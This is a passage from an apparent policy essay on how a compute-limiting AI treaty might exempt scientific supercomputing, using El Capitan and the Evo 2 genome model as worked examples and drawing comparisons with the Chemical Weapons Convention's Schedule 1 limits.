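Drafters could exempt every project below a fixed number of operations, whatever its purpose. The rule would be the same for everyone, and a small university group could follow it without explaining its work. A ceiling of 10²⁴ operations would exempt any simulation limited by memory speed, because even a full year of such work on El Capitan takes about 5.5 × 10²³. A simulation that consists mostly of dense matrix products would reach the ceiling after 6.4 days on the whole machine. Exempting a full year of that work would require a ceiling of 5.7 × 10²⁵, 57 times the strictest training limit.

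Those figures assume that inspectors can count the operations a program performs. Chip-hours, the number of chips multiplied by the hours they run, are easier to count. Baker and colleagues suggest putting an electricity meter on each server's power supply and protecting the meter with tamper-evident packaging and cameras. The computing industry already bills by chip-hours, so many ways of counting them would probably work.

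But an inspector who knows only the chip-hours has to assume that every chip ran at full speed in a short number format. At full speed in FP16, MI300As would reach 10²⁴ operations in 283,000 chip-hours, or 6.3 hours on all of El Capitan. The 2,000 simulations in the earlier surrogate example would take 800,000 chip-hours, which the inspector would have to count as up to 2.8 × 10²⁴ operations, although training the surrogate itself took about 10¹³ operations.

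Emulating FP64 would lower the effective ceiling for science even further. At 37 FP8 operations for each FP64 operation, a meter would reach 10²⁴ when the program had done only 2.7 × 10²² useful FP64 operations. Inspectors could reduce the count to allow for emulation, but they would first have to establish that the program was emulating FP64 and not training a model.

Of the six designs, this one is the hardest for a state to abuse on a large machine, provided that inspectors add up related jobs. It is hard to abuse because it leaves a great deal of science subject to the rules.

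### Declared purpose and the case of Evo 2

A purpose rule would let scientists run large jobs in any format, on any machine, if they declared what the work was for and inspectors could confirm it. Baker and colleagues list several ways to handle non-AI work on AI chips. The operator could move it to ordinary processors, or do the task with a neural network so that inspectors could check it with methods designed for AI. Or inspectors could rerun part of the program, classify it from its code or data traffic, or look at everything if the work is not sensitive.

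Open inspection would work for a climate centre, which can show its code to anyone. A weapons laboratory would have to rely on sealed equipment that does not yet exist in usable form, or persuade other states to trust it. Moving a warhead simulation to ordinary processors would help only if those processors were poor at AI, and LineShine shows that a large machine without accelerators can still train a model.

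The rule is harder to apply when the science is itself AI. Brixi, Durrant and colleagues, in *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, trained a model on DNA from bacteria, plants, animals and other organisms. It can predict whether many mutations are harmful, including some in BRCA1, a gene linked to breast cancer, and it can write new DNA sequences. It has 40.3 billion parameters and trained on 9.3 trillion tokens, each a single letter of DNA. The usual rule of thumb gives

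6 × 40.3 billion × 9.3 trillion ≈ 2.25 × 10²⁴ operations,

the same figure that Brixi and colleagues report. That is more than twice the 10²⁴ limit in the draft treaty and about two-thirds of their estimate for DeepSeek-V3, a general language model. El Capitan could train Evo 2 in about 40 hours.

Other biological models also fall in the range the draft would control. The figure for the smaller Evo 2 comes from the same rule of thumb, and the other figures come from Brixi and colleagues.

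| Model | Training operations | Treatment in the draft without a carve-out |
|---|---|---|
| Evo 1 | 1.26 × 10²² | needs approval |
| Evo 2, smaller version | 9.4 × 10²² | needs approval |
| xTrimo | 6.0 × 10²³ | needs approval |
| ESM 3 | 1.07 × 10²⁴ | banned |
| Evo 2, larger version | 2.25 × 10²⁴ | banned |

Inspectors could not identify Evo 2 as science from its operations, chips or code. It learns by predicting the next token, as a language model does, and it reads its input as bytes, which can also encode English text. Inspectors would therefore have to check the training data, and a sample would be enough. The main phase of training made about 516,000 updates, each using 16.8 million tokens. If 1% of those updates had secretly used ordinary text, a random sample of 300 would have about a 95% chance of including at least one of them. The sample would contain five billion letters, which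 a laptop could scan for anything that is not DNA. Inspectors would also need to rerun parts of the training to confirm that the team had used the data it showed them.

Even a genuine genome project can advance general AI. The genome model Evo 2 uses a new design called StripedHyena 2, which Brixi and colleagues found up to three times as fast to train as an optimised transformer on very long sequences. Scher and colleagues would allow training above 10²² operations only with methods on an approved list, partly because new methods could make dangerous AI cheaper to build. Under their proposal, Evo 2 would need an exemption for its size and a separate decision on its design.

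A model built for science can still be harmful. President Biden's executive order set a reporting threshold of 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, a thousandth of its general threshold, according to Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives*. Evo 2's developers excluded viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms from its training data, and tests suggested that this made the model perform poorly on human viruses. They acknowledge that further training could undo this. An agreement aimed only at superintelligence might reasonably exempt Evo 2, while one aimed at biological weapons might restrict it more tightly than a chatbot.

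### Amounts and purposes in the Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention faces the same problem, because many toxic chemicals have peaceful uses. It treats a toxic chemical as a weapon unless a state holds it for a permitted purpose. According to OPCW, the organisation that oversees the convention, these purposes include industry, farming, research, medicine, protection against chemical weapons, and military uses that do not depend on a chemical's toxicity. The type and quantity must also fit the stated purpose, so a state cannot justify a large stockpile of nerve agent by saying it is for medical research. OPCW's *What is a Chemical Weapon?* calls this requirement the "Principle of Consistency".

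The strictest rules cover Schedule 1, a list of chemicals that states have made into weapons and that have little other use. US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* sets out these limits:

| Place | Limit on Schedule 1 chemicals | Checks |
|---|---|---|
| Whole country | 1 tonne held at any time, and 1 tonne acquired per year | annual declarations |
| One small-scale production site | within the national limit; reaction vessels of at most 100 litres | on-site inspection and instruments |
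| One other site for protective work | 10 kilograms per year | on-site inspection and instruments |
| Other sites for research or medicine | 10 kilograms per year each | on-site inspection and instruments |
| Small research or medical laboratories | under 100 grams per year each | none |

A compute agreement could copy much of this. Small projects would need no declaration, larger ones would need a stated purpose and inspection, and each country would have a total allowance for scientific AI. Proposals to restrict the links between groups of chips resemble the limit on vessel size, since both make it difficult to use the permitted equipment for large-scale production. The convention also makes a very narrow exception for saxitoxin, a shellfish poison. States normally give 30 days' notice before sending Schedule 1 chemicals abroad, but they may send up to five milligrams of saxitoxin for medical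 or diagnostic use and give notice at the time.

The comparison is weaker on measurement. An inspector can weigh a chemical and test a sample, but a computing operation leaves nothing to weigh, so a computing allowance depends on records made while the machine runs. The harm also grows differently. A hundred grams of nerve agent is far less useful to an army than a hundred tonnes, whereas a state needs to train a forbidden model only once and can then copy it. A computing allowance would therefore need a limit on each training run as well as an annual total.

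The Chemical Weapons Convention offers little support for exempting government laboratories. Sites that make Schedule 1 chemicals for protective work must accept inspectors, though how often they are inspected depends partly on the risk and the type of work. But members of the convention have given up chemical weapons, so their laboratories have no legal weapon designs to protect. Because a nuclear weapons laboratory does have such designs, its government would find the same inspections much harder to accept.

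### A metered share of machine time

The last design would exempt a science machine as long as AI training took up no more than a fixed share of its time. It would suit centres that mostly run simulations but also train surrogates. Their scientists could work normally until AI training reached that limit. Further AI projects would then have to wait or move to a monitored site.

Inspectors would need to measure how much of the machine's time went to AI training. Baker and colleagues think that, for a rule limiting only AI development, it can be enough to measure this and then examine the AI work closely. Most simulation codes could then stay closed to inspectors. However, they would need a reliable way to identify training and a rule for programs that combine a neural network with a simulation.

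A percentage that sounds modest can allow a great deal of training. This table again assumes training at 35% of FP16 peak:

| Machine | Share of a year needed for 10²⁴ operations | Operations possible in 5% of a year |
|---|---|---|
| Venado | 3.5% | 1.4 × 10²⁴ |
| LineShine | 0.8% | 6 × 10²⁴ |
| Frontier | 0.6% | 8 × 10²⁴ |
| El Capitan | 0.2% | 2.4 × 10²⁵ |

A 5% share would let El Capitan train ten models the size of Evo 2 every year. Drafters could replace the percentage with the same cap for every machine, such as 10²⁴ operations a year. That would be more than enough for surrogates and ORBIT, but not enough for Evo 2.

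The allowance would then be smaller than the error in measuring power use. Kimpson, Baker and Graham give two estimates of how much of a machine's capacity could be used without showing up in power readings, and the lower is 5.9%. A training run of 10²⁴ operations would need 0.2% of El Capitan's capacity for a year, about one-thirtieth as much.
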